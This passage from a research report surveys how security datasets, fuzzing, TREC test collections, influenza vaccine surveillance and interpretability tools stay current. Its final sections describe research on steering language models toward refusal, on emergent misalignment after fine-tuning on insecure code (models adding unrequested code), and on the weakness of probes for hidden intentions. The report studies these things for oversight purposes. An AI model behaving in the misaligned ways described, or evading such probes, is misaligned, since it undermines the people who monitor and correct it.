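Attackers caused some of this decay, but the study can't show how much, because Google also kept changing Android and the makers of harmless apps kept changing their products. Kan and colleagues also tested detectors for malicious Windows programs and PDF files, and found less drift there.

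This work required a collection of apps that was continually updated. The apps came from AndroZoo, a public archive that keeps gathering apps from Google's store and others and records a date for each. It held more than 8.5 million apps in early 2019 and over 22.6 million when Kan and colleagues wrote their paper. Pendlebury and colleagues cite the archive's size and dates as one reason they studied Android.

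The longer record also corrected one of their conclusions. In the first study, which ended with apps from 2016, a neural network seemed to hold up better over time than the older methods. In the larger collection, it was again ahead over two years, by 0.64 to 0.61, but the lead was gone after four.

Even an archive like this can't be completely up to date. Researchers label its apps by how many antivirus programs flag them, and those verdicts take about a year to settle. The newest malware, which is the most important for training a detector, therefore has the least reliable labels.

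### Fuzzing

A malware dataset describes particular programs, while fuzzing works on almost any program. A computer feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash or hang. The developer can then use that input to reproduce the fault, and many such faults turn out to be security flaws.

Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin published the first fuzzing study in 1990. They sent random characters to the standard Unix utilities, and between a quarter and a third of them crashed or hung. In 2020 Miller and colleagues repeated the test with barely updated tools. Nine of 74 utilities failed on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD. Developers had rewritten or replaced much of this software in thirty years, but the crude original method still found faults in it.

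Newer fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches, then keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, since December 2016. It had reported over 9,000 bugs by November 2018, according to Google (2018), and the project's pages listed over 25,000 bugs in 375 projects by January 2021. The latest totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, from May 2025, are more than 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects.

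Those totals imply roughly 390 bugs a month in the first two years, 615 in the next two and 480 after that. The last total may be stricter than the earlier ones because it counts bugs that the service helped to identify and fix. The service has continued to find bugs, though Google had to keep adding projects to maintain that rate.

A fuzzer stays useful as a program changes because it stores little about that program. When developers release a new version, the fuzzer runs again and finds bugs in that version. Attackers can't invalidate the results by changing their methods, because the developers control the program under test. But attackers can run fuzzers too, so the developers have to find the bugs first.

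Each project needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the right part of the program. Someone has to write and maintain it, and the fuzzer never tests code that the harness doesn't reach. In 2024 Google used AI to write additional harnesses and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two decades, even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing the library for years. Fuzzing is also poor at finding flaws that don't cause crashes or other detectable errors, such as a page that fails to require a password.

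### A class of bug that lasted for decades

Many of the flaws that fuzzers find are memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls what gets written can sometimes take over the machine. The Morris worm, which spread across the Internet in 1988, exploited an error of this kind.

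In 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that memory-safety errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year from 2006 to 2018. During that period, Microsoft released several new versions of Windows and kept adding defences.

The mix of memory error types changed a lot. Overflows in the part of memory called the stack, once the most common type, had almost disappeared. Errors in which a program uses memory after releasing it surged around 2013 to 2015, mainly in web browsers, and fell once Microsoft added a defence against them. Other types then took their place. A tool built in 2006 to catch stack overflows would have lost most of its value by 2018, while the advice to stop writing new code in C and C++ would have been just as good.

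Google's Android team acted on that advice, and from about 2019 it wrote more and more of its new code in languages that prevent these errors, including Rust. Memory-safety errors were 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and under 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in their share over those years was not merely the result of other flaws becoming more common.

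The fall was surprisingly fast, given that the team had not rewritten most of the old code. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once the new code was safe, continued repairs to the old code reduced the vulnerabilities that remained.

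The 70% share was therefore stable for a known reason, not a law of software, and by 2022 it no longer held on Android because developers had removed the cause. The counts had by then helped developers identify which change would do the most good. But the counts also depend on what people look for. Google's analysts found that half of the flaws whose discovery they attribute to AI let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. They think this is largely because researchers use their AI tools on critical systems.

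### What attackers' reactions cost

Premise 2, even in its revised wording, describes the malware detectors well. Their examples went out of date within two years, and the only reliable way to update them from 2014 malware to 2016 malware was to collect more. The premise describes fuzzing poorly, because fuzzing has hardly any record that could go out of date. It partly fits the CVE list, whose old entries last, although adding new ones takes more resources every year.

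Attackers' reactions also reduce the value of some true and current information. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can learn from it where the flaw was and exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In the same 2019 talk, Miller said that attackers by then seldom did this to Microsoft's products in the first month after a patch, and that they mostly used zero-days, which are flaws the company did not yet know about.

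By 2026 that pattern no longer held across the industry. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to ones that companies had already disclosed, possibly because AI tools can work out an attack from the fix. Mascellino gives the example of a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of its disclosure and five more groups soon after. Open-source projects have a particular problem because they make their fixes in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now use those fixes to build an attack before the official announcement.

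An entry in a register is therefore most useful in its first few days, when it is also most likely to be unanalyzed. A one-year generation is much too long a unit for this part of the infrastructure.

Attackers are also widening their choice of targets as browsers and phones become harder to break into, according to Google's findings reported by SecurityBrief UK. Nearly half of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025 were in business software and equipment. SC Media's *Actively exploited zero-days rise as surveillance firms ramp up abuse* lists totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so better browsers did not bring a steady decline. Attackers might have used many more zero-days without the work on browsers, but its benefit is hard to measure because the number of attacks in a given year already includes the attackers' response to everything defenders have built.

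## Text retrieval tests and influenza surveillance, which are renewed every year

NIST, whose analysts could not keep up with the vulnerability database, also runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which tests programs that search large collections of documents. Much of TREC's content is deliberately replaced every year. Its organisers decide how many new questions to set, so their workload doesn't automatically grow with the amount of text that exists. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a different kind of yearly renewal for influenza, in which laboratories keep collecting new viruses because last year's vaccine may work badly against them.

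### How TREC builds a test

*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. In 1991 Donna Harman of NIST assembled about 750,000 documents for DARPA, mostly news articles and government text, and suggested opening them to everyone. About 25 organisations took part in the first TREC in 1992. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part, according to *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026).

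A TREC test consists of documents, topics (descriptions of what someone wants to know) and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Each spring NIST releases new topics. Participants run their programs on them and send back ranked lists of documents. Assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge the results before a workshop in November.

NIST merges the top documents from many of the participants' lists into a pool, and the assessors judge only the pool, because judging all 750,000 documents for each of fifty topics would take 37.5 million decisions. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

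NIST then scores each list, often by average precision. If a topic has three relevant documents and a program ranks them first, third and sixth, the share of relevant documents in the list down to each of those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average precision is the mean of these shares, about 0.72. The program's overall score is its mean score over all topics.

Pooling could be unfair to a program written later, because nobody judged the documents that only it would have found. Justin Zobel tested this by removing the relevant documents that only one participant had found and rescoring that participant without them. On the 1996 collection the difference averaged 0.5% and was never more than 3.5%, so researchers could reuse the old judgments on programs that had not taken part. But the programs Zobel rescored came from the same year as the rest of the pool, and a later program that searched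 in a very different way might lose more. Collections also grew, and by 2005 some pools were so shallow for the size of the collection that one type of document crowded out the others, which made the scores unfair to programs that found the less common types.

### What TREC kept and what it replaced

TREC is divided into tracks, each with its own task. The two original tracks were ad hoc search, which runs new queries on a fixed set of documents, and routing, which runs fixed queries on a stream of new documents. Both had ended by 2000. Other tracks covered the Web, recorded speech, video, spam, genomics and legal documents. Several current tracks test retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents and writes an answer that cites them.

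Only four of the ten tracks in 2025 were among the seven that NIST's *Call for Participation* listed for 2026. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) required every current track to reapply and warned that the committee would generally have to end an old track to make room for a new one. Few other projects in this report have such a regular way of ending old work.

TREC used its document collections for longer than its questions. Its original discs of news and government text were used for ad hoc search from 1992 to 1999 and for a question-answering track until 2001. Two collections of government web pages served three tracks between 1999 and 2008. In a survey by Rowe and colleagues, 47% of American respondents had used TREC collections for tasks that TREC never set, and 71% had applied its evaluation methods to other collections.

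TREC also keeps the lists that participants submitted. The preferred way of scoring has changed over the years, and anyone with the old lists can score them again by a new method. Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, used the archive to test whether search programs had improved. After adjusting the scores because the questions differ from year to year, they found little or no evidence of improvement from 1994 to 2008.

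That is awkward for TREC, because NIST's *About TREC* says that effectiveness roughly doubled in the first six years. Rowe and colleagues also cite a study in which one program, SMART, improved by 20 to 25% a year up to 1997 when its makers reran each version on the 1992 collection. Perhaps most of the general improvement came before 1994 and SMART was catching up. Zobel and colleagues think TREC should have made tracking progress part of its job. They also think fifty topics are too few to detect small but real gains.

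Keeping some old questions is a partial remedy. From 2022 to 2025, the video search task used a fixed set of queries alongside the new ones so that its organisers could track progress over the four years, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025*.

TREC's yearly renewal didn't always keep pace with changes in Web search. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on Web search from the early 2000s because its collections were much smaller than those the search companies used.

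### The estimate of three to five dollars back per dollar

NIST commissioned the research organisation RTI International to find out whether TREC had been worth the money. In the resulting study, Rowe and colleagues put TREC's costs from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. The total covers the first 18 conferences and the year of preparation before them.

The benefits were harder to estimate. The researchers had hoped to ask users how much more they would have spent without TREC, but many said they would have worked on something else. So the researchers asked respondents whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their organisation, and raised or lowered the amount until the answer changed.

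The first amount came from a formula:

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly fee for joining a library of language data, and N is the number of staff working on search. R is the share of those staff whose work the respondent knew, and V is the yearly cost of one employee, about $146,000. P is a percentage that started at 50%, and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. For a company with ten such staff, all known to the respondent, and five years of use, the first question would be whether TREC had been worth at least $4.7 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that answers in such surveys can depend on the number people see first.

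The values that American respondents gave added up to $105 million. Including an estimate for organisations that had not answered raised the total to $153 million. After discounting both benefits and costs at 7% a year, the study reported at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits per dollar of cost.

Several choices probably pushed the figure up. The survey went out through TREC's mailing list and a professional group for search researchers, so people who valued TREC were more likely to see it and answer. The calculation assumes that nobody would have started anything like TREC in 18 years, although Rowe and colleagues thought another agency might eventually have done so. The calculation also leaves out participants' working time. About 86% of the reported value came from companies, which had only 28 respondents.

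But the study also left out some large benefits to foreign organisations and to the public, who got better search engines. The search company Inktomi, for example, based its engine on a formula from a TREC paper. Respondents guessed that Web users in 2009 could find things in about half the time they had needed in 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. If those guesses are right, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching without TREC. Rowe and colleagues sensibly kept this number out of the ratio, since nobody can say confidently how much of Google's improvement came from TREC.

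The lower ratio would still be slightly above one if users had overstated TREC's value threefold. The study's yearly figures also show TREC recovering everything spent on it by the end of 1993, which counts against the strict form of premise 1, though the timing is rough because respondents gave totals for all their years of use. *Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, found that organisations using TREC's results had better search performance, but this may be because good research groups are keener to use them.

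The study estimated the value of TREC as a whole. It doesn't separate the value of each year's new topics from that of the old collections, and we would need that separation to judge with the simple model whether yearly renewal was worthwhile.

### How laboratories keep influenza vaccines up to date

Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, and variants that people's existing antibodies no longer recognise spread more easily. The circulating viruses therefore slowly come to differ from those most people are immune to. This process, called antigenic drift, makes old vaccines less effective.

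WHO set up its influenza network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, in 1952. *The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (Zhang and Wood, 2018) reports that the network grew from 26 laboratories to 152 institutions in 113 countries. National laboratories test samples from patients and send some of the viruses to one of seven collaborating centres. Scientists there sequence the viruses and check whether antibodies against earlier strains, usually from infected ferrets, still block them. WHO recommends strains for the next vaccine twice a year, around February for the northern winter and around September for the southern one. Manufacturers then need about six months to make the vaccine.

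The influenza viruses in circulation can change considerably in six months. In June 2025, after experts had chosen the vaccine strains for the northern winter of 2025–26, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a drifted form of the H3N2 virus, subclade K. Maloney, Reeves and colleagues report in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* that, by February 2026, 93% of the H3N2 viruses that American laboratories had genetically characterised were subclade K.

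They estimated how well the vaccine worked by comparing patients with similar symptoms. Some tested positive for influenza and others tested negative. If the vaccine works, fewer of the positive group should have had it. The formula is

effectiveness = (1 − odds ratio) × 100%,

where the odds ratio is the odds of vaccination among positive patients divided by the odds among negative ones. Among adults in hospital, 37% of the positive patients and 40% of the negative ones had had the vaccine. This gives an odds ratio of about 0.88 and an effectiveness of only 12%. After adjusting for age, place, date of illness and other differences, Maloney and colleagues put it at 30%. More than half of the estimate therefore comes from the adjustments, which are reasonable, but they could not cover everything, such as patients' other illnesses.

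| US season | Main viruses compared with the vaccine | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | mostly similar | 60% |
| 2014–15 | drifted H3N2 | 19% |
| 2018–19 | drifted H3N2 | 29% |
| 2022–23 | mostly similar | 30% |
| 2025–26 (interim) | drifted H3N2 | 22–34% in adults, 38–41% in children |

The 2025–26 figures are for outpatient visits. The CDC usually says that vaccination cuts the risk of illness by 40 to 60% when the match is good, and effectiveness was below that range in most of the poorly matched seasons. In 2022–23, however, it was only 30% despite a good match. Vaccines tend to work less well against H3N2 than against other influenza viruses, and less well in older people, so a poor match only partly explains low effectiveness.

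The drift seems to have made little difference in Europe. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (2026) put effectiveness against influenza A at 25–45% and described this as similar to other seasons. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* likewise reported laboratory tests in which vaccinated people's antibody levels against the vaccine strain were only 1.62 times those against subclade K.

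These comparisons can't show what would happen if WHO stopped updating the vaccine, because even a badly matched vaccine is usually based on a strain from the last few years. If manufacturers kept using the same strain, the mismatch with circulating viruses would grow.

### What the influenza network costs and what it may be worth

The influenza surveillance network cost about $56.5 million to run in 2010, according to a 2011 WHO agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under the agreement, companies that use the network to make vaccines, tests or drugs pay WHO a total equal to half of that cost. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the total as $28 million a year, which is spent on preparing for pandemics rather than on running the network.

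The agreement followed a dispute over who benefits from shared samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Yearly renewal depends on people continuing to send in new material, a weakness TREC shares because its pools come from the lists its participants submit.

No one seems to have measured the network's benefit separately from that of vaccination. Maloney and colleagues cite estimates that vaccination prevented 71,000 hospitalisations and 4,300 deaths in the United States in 2022–23, and 180,000 hospitalisations and 12,000 deaths in 2024–25. But an older vaccine would also have protected some of those people.

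Suppose, purely for illustration, that keeping the strains current accounted for only a tenth of the deaths prevented in 2024–25, or 1,200 deaths. At its 2010 cost, the network would have spent about $47,000 per death prevented, not counting deaths prevented in other countries. The network has grown since 2010, but it would still look cheap at twice that cost. However, *Strategic Investment in Surveillance for Pandemic Preparedness*, by Fan, Smitham and colleagues, says that more needs to be known about the costs and effectiveness of monitoring respiratory infections, and calls for independent evaluation.

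### Whether this design could cope with an unfamiliar target

TREC and the influenza network are built in much the same way. TREC's topics and the network's vaccine strains expire, but each has a lasting organisation that can produce the next version, with trained people, agreed methods, a timetable and partners who supply new material. Old content is still useful as a reference, since laboratories need earlier viruses to measure how far new ones have drifted.

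A critic could say that neither target ever changed very much. A vaccine maker could replace one influenza strain with another and use the same factory. Search programs came to work in completely different ways, but for most of TREC's history their task was to put relevant documents at the top of a list. An AI system built in a new way might not allow such a simple substitution.

The influenza network has faced two larger jumps. In April 2009 laboratories quickly identified a new H1N1 virus that had come from pigs. Manufacturers made a vaccine, but most American doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The second jump was COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. *Infectious disease control* reports that the network contributed laboratory testing, genetic sequencing and data sharing. Its influenza strains and vaccine recommendations were no help against a coronavirus, but its laboratories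 and staff were useful. COVID-19 is only a moderately hard test, though, because the coronavirus is also a respiratory virus and laboratories could detect it with the same basic technique.

TREC's move to AI-generated answers changed the task itself. Assessors can judge a document once, and researchers can reuse that judgment for years. But two AI systems rarely write the same answer, so researchers can't simply look up judgments of old answers to score a new one. TREC could carry over its document collections, its yearly schedule and its way of judging whether a cited source is relevant, but it has not yet found an accepted replacement for the reusable judgments. The AutoJudge track, new in 2026, compares AI models' assessments with those of people. NIST still describes automatic assessment as a research topic and says that reproducing past TREC rankings is not enough to validate it.

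The critic is therefore right that a new kind of target can make part of the method obsolete as well as the content. In both cases, it was mostly the ability to build a replacement that survived. That ability has some value, but it does not guarantee that the replacement will be ready in time.

Both fields kept the same basic way of checking results through all these changes. A laboratory can establish whether a patient has the virus, and a person can usually tell whether a document or an answer is what they were looking for. Assessors disagree about relevance, but Soboroff and Awad note that the ranking of search methods hardly changes when different people judge. Alignment researchers have a comparable check for some behaviour, such as whether a model followed an instruction. Their check for whether a model is hiding its intentions is much weaker, so a team that renewed its test for this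 every year could not easily tell whether the new version worked.

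## How far findings and tools from inside one AI model work in another

Researchers look inside AI models partly because a model's answers may not reveal its goals. If they had to start from nothing with every new model, the strongest form of premise 4 would apply to their work. Chris Olah and colleagues considered this risk as early as 2020, in an article that Trott (2025) quotes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. If different neural networks had little in common inside, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

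How bad this would be depends on what researchers want to reuse. It may be a tool fitted to one model, such as a detector for false statements, a finding about a mechanism, such as which parts of the model keep track of the previous word, or a method for making tools, which they apply anew to each model. A method can remain useful even if every tool it produced has stopped working, as the influenza laboratories' procedures stay in use after each year's vaccine strains are replaced.

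### Probes and directions

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, these numbers depend on the text. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but a model with only two is easier to picture.

Suppose this model's two activations average (4, 1) when it reads positive film reviews and (2, 1) when it reads negative ones. The difference, (2, 0), is the model's direction for positive sentiment. A researcher can use it as a probe, a tool for reading information out of the activations. A new review with activations (3.7, 1.2) is probably positive, because its first number is above 3, the midpoint between the two averages. The researcher can also steer the model by adding (2, 0) to its activations as it writes, which should make the text more positive.

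Suppose a second model holds the same information in a different arrangement, so that whenever the first model has (x, y), the second has (y, 2x). Adding (2, 0) to the second model's activations would change the wrong number. But someone who runs both models on the same texts can work out the rule from the paired activations and convert (2, 0) into the right direction for the second model, (0, 4). Software that converts positions between versions of the reference genome does a similar job. Two real models may not be related by such a simple rule, so researchers have to test whether they are.

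### A test on 110 pairs of models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test, on 11 open-weight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral). Each model served as a source of tools for the other ten, making 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts each of the target model's activations as a weighted sum of the source's. The prompts had no labels, such as which answers were correct.

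They used these maps to transfer three tools between models. The first was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse even a request to name three jobs in computer programming. The second was a correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions and used to pick the best of several candidate answers. They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The third was a sentiment probe for film reviews.

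They measured success by recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0).

E_0 is the result with no tool, E_native is the result with a tool built in the target model, and E_carried is the result with the tool from the other model. For refusal, E is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. If a model normally refuses 2% of them, 82% with its own direction and 42% with a carried one, recovery is (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%. For correctness, E is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

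| Prompts used to fit the map | Steering towards refusal | Correctness on ARC | Correctness on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| 600 school mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

The negative figure means the model chose answers less accurately with the carried direction than without it. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the carried direction's effect on refusal did not come merely from disturbing the model. With just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the ordinary questions, recovery for refusal averaged 102%, although the weakest of 500 runs reached only 44%.

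The 102% recovery comes from comparing the transferred direction with the model's own at one steering strength per model, so it doesn't mean the transferred direction is better. A single run over the full range of strengths gave 95%. For refusal, the size and family of the models made little difference. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered a 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery, and the reverse gave 96%. The choice of models mattered more for the ARC direction, and the two smallest models were often poor sources for it.

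### Why the choice of prompts matters so much

In the two-number example, suppose someone fitted the map on texts where the first number hardly varied. The regression could not estimate how that number carries over to the second model, so the carried direction would be close to zero. This seems to have happened to the refusal direction when the map was fitted on school mathematics questions, because they hardly vary in whether a model should refuse them.

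Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a coverage score, c. Think of the tool as a sum of perpendicular parts with lengths a_i. Let s_i be how much the map's training prompts vary along each part, and let λ be a penalty that discourages the regression from fitting noise. The map keeps a fraction s_i/(s_i + λ) of each part, and

c² = Σ a_i² [s_i/(s_i + λ)]² / Σ a_i².

If λ is 1 and a tool has two equal parts, with prompts that vary by 9 along the first and not at all along the second, the map keeps 0.9 of the first part and none of the second. This makes c about 0.64.

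They then proved a limit on the error. If the two models' activations really are related linearly on the prompts in question, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

ignoring noise, where κ is a number of at least 1 that depends on the tool and the pair of models. At c = 1 the two directions coincide. In the experiments, refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, compared with 4% for those below 0.8.

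This explains why the map recovered only 16% of the ARC gain even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC itself. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map was fitted only on questions. The same point also explains why other researchers had found that maps fitted on one subject fail on another. AlphaFold-style systems were similarly limited where the Protein Data Bank had few examples.

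The coverage score can't be used to tell which models are alike, because the proof assumes the linear relation between them. When Armstrong and colleagues used the same training prompts throughout, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do well at refusal. The need for coverage could also be a serious problem for alignment. Harmful instructions are easy to collect, but to transfer a probe for hidden intentions from one model to another, researchers would presumably need prompts on which both models' intentions vary, and they may not know which prompts those are.

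### Limits of the test, and how cheap it is to start again

All eleven of these models came out in 2024, so Armstrong and colleagues mostly tested whether tools work across contemporary models, not across generations. Developers that year used similar designs and probably much of the same web text. The result makes it more plausible that tools will work in successor models but doesn't test this, and it can't show whether they would work in a different kind of network.

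Each tool was also a single direction, about the simplest tool an interpretability researcher can make. Fitting a map requires activations from both models. Outside researchers can get those for open-weight models, but for a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer gives access to can fit the map.

Carrying a direction over from another model saved little work in Armstrong and colleagues' tests. They could build a new refusal direction in the target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, with 97% recovery, so there was hardly any reason to import one. Carrying helped more with correctness, because it avoided the need to label answers for the target. But on ARC, the carried direction only did about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. One built from 200 labelled questions did better, with 109% recovery against 88% for the carried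 direction.

In the simple model, finding a direction again in a new language model takes so little work that its carry-over share hardly matters. The labelled prompts used to find it are the part worth sharing, and they are ordinary text that any language model can take as input.

The method for turning prompts into directions also carried over well. It produced a working refusal direction in 10 of the 11 models, a working correctness direction in 9 models for ARC and all 11 for TruthfulQA, and a sentiment probe in all 11, though the probe was weak in a small Qwen model. The method needed some adjustment because the refusal direction in the largest Qwen model worked only at a later layer than in the others. The recovery figures exclude models in which a tool failed from the start.

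### A case where random directions did as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a much less encouraging result from four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and these models began adding code to answers when nobody had asked for it. Syed counted such answers on 115 prompts and defined each model's misalignment direction as the difference between its average activations before and after the training.

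Within a single model, subtracting the direction removed 21 to 51 of the unwanted answers, and in three of the four models random directions of the same size had little effect. Syed then used linear maps to carry the directions between models. In 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction removed 13 to 46 unwanted answers, but in all six a random direction of the same size removed at least half as many. The effect of the carried directions was therefore apparently not specific to misalignment in the new model.

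Two differences between the studies might explain the conflicting results. Syed fitted the maps on the 115 test prompts, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used thousands. Syed was also trying to stop a habit. Any large enough disturbance may do that, but a random one is unlikely to produce a polite refusal, as Armstrong and colleagues' steering did. Model size is a less likely cause, because steering towards refusal carried over to their two smallest models with 97% and 102% recovery. Nobody has run both experiments under the same conditions, so the conflict is unresolved. Any claim that a tool has carried over needs at least a comparison with random directions.

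### Feature dictionaries

A direction captures one concept that the researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to find thousands at once. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as nationalities or cardinal numbers. Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each model, and often for each layer.

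Rebuilding a large collection of dictionaries for every model release takes far more resources than writing 32 prompts. Google DeepMind said that Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the computing needed to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

A dictionary often still works when developers modify a model instead of replacing it. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), researchers deleted half the weights of a Gemma 3 model and kept using the original dictionary. The share of the activations' variation that the dictionary failed to reproduce rose from 1.1% to only 2.4% when they chose the weights carefully, and to 7.7% when they used a cruder method. Much of what researchers find in a model also seems to hold after further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a "toxic persona" feature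 became more active when as little as 5% of the new training data was incorrect, although the model did not visibly misbehave until the share was at least 25%. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* found that a direction from one misaligned version of a model worked on other versions.

The evidence is weaker for separately trained models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred dictionaries from small models to larger ones in the same family. The transferred dictionaries were clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, but they were a good starting point for further training and cut the computing needed to reach a high standard by 30 to 50%. That reduction was measured on two tiny models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, trained on the same data.

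Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used one dictionary for several models instead of a separate one for each. They trained a common set of coordinates on four models from different families, then froze it. They later added a fifth model, OLMo, by training only a translation into and out of those coordinates, for which 10,000 matched positions in text were enough. The dictionary, trained in the common coordinates, describes each activation with 32 of its 32,768 features. When two models read the same text, about 24 of the 32 features typically agreed, and OLMo did as well as the original four. Probes also transferred between models with hardly any loss.

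But Kim and colleagues included only models that passed a compatibility test, which used activations to match texts between the candidate and an existing Llama model. Candidates scored either above 90% or below 5%. If the next generation of models scores below 5%, the shared tools will be useless for it. OLMo has more activations per layer than the common coordinates can hold, so translating its activations in and out lost about a quarter of their variation. Developers who keep making larger models would run into this limit repeatedly.

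When few features carry over from one model to another, part of the cause is the dictionaries used to find them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting points. Only 20% of the features in one dictionary had a good single match in another. Combinations of several features did better, but still reproduced only 57% of a graph showing how features influence one another.

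### What it would mean for two models to share a mechanism

Researchers can try a tool on a new model and measure the result, but to test whether a finding about a mechanism holds there too, they first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism.

Many findings from inside language models concern attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes the current one. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott) gives the example of a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model connect adjectives to their nouns. That statement will almost certainly be false of another model, and even of the same model retrained from a different random start, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

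Trott proposes five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. The components might do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or have similarly arranged weights. Only doing the same job is strictly necessary. Each of the others, when it holds, lets a researcher predict something more specific about an unexamined model.

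To test this, Trott used Pythia, a set of open models whose developers released copies saved during training and repeated the training from different random starts. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine starts each. These heads formed at almost the same point in training in all the models, after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

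Where the heads appeared was much less consistent than when they formed. In the smallest model they appeared sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, and models of different sizes agreed even less. So a catalogue of where each mechanism sits would be out of date once the model was replaced, but a statement about when it forms held across all four sizes. Similarly, Internet researchers found that the shape of a distribution lasted but its parameters had to be measured again.

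This is an easy case, as Trott acknowledges. All the models learned from the same data, and attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do. Trott also measured which tokens the heads attend to, but not how removing the heads changes the model's answers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against treating one kind of evidence as another. Activations that predict refusal may not cause it, and a successful steering experiment shows that the change works under the conditions tested, but not that researchers have found the mechanism of refusal.

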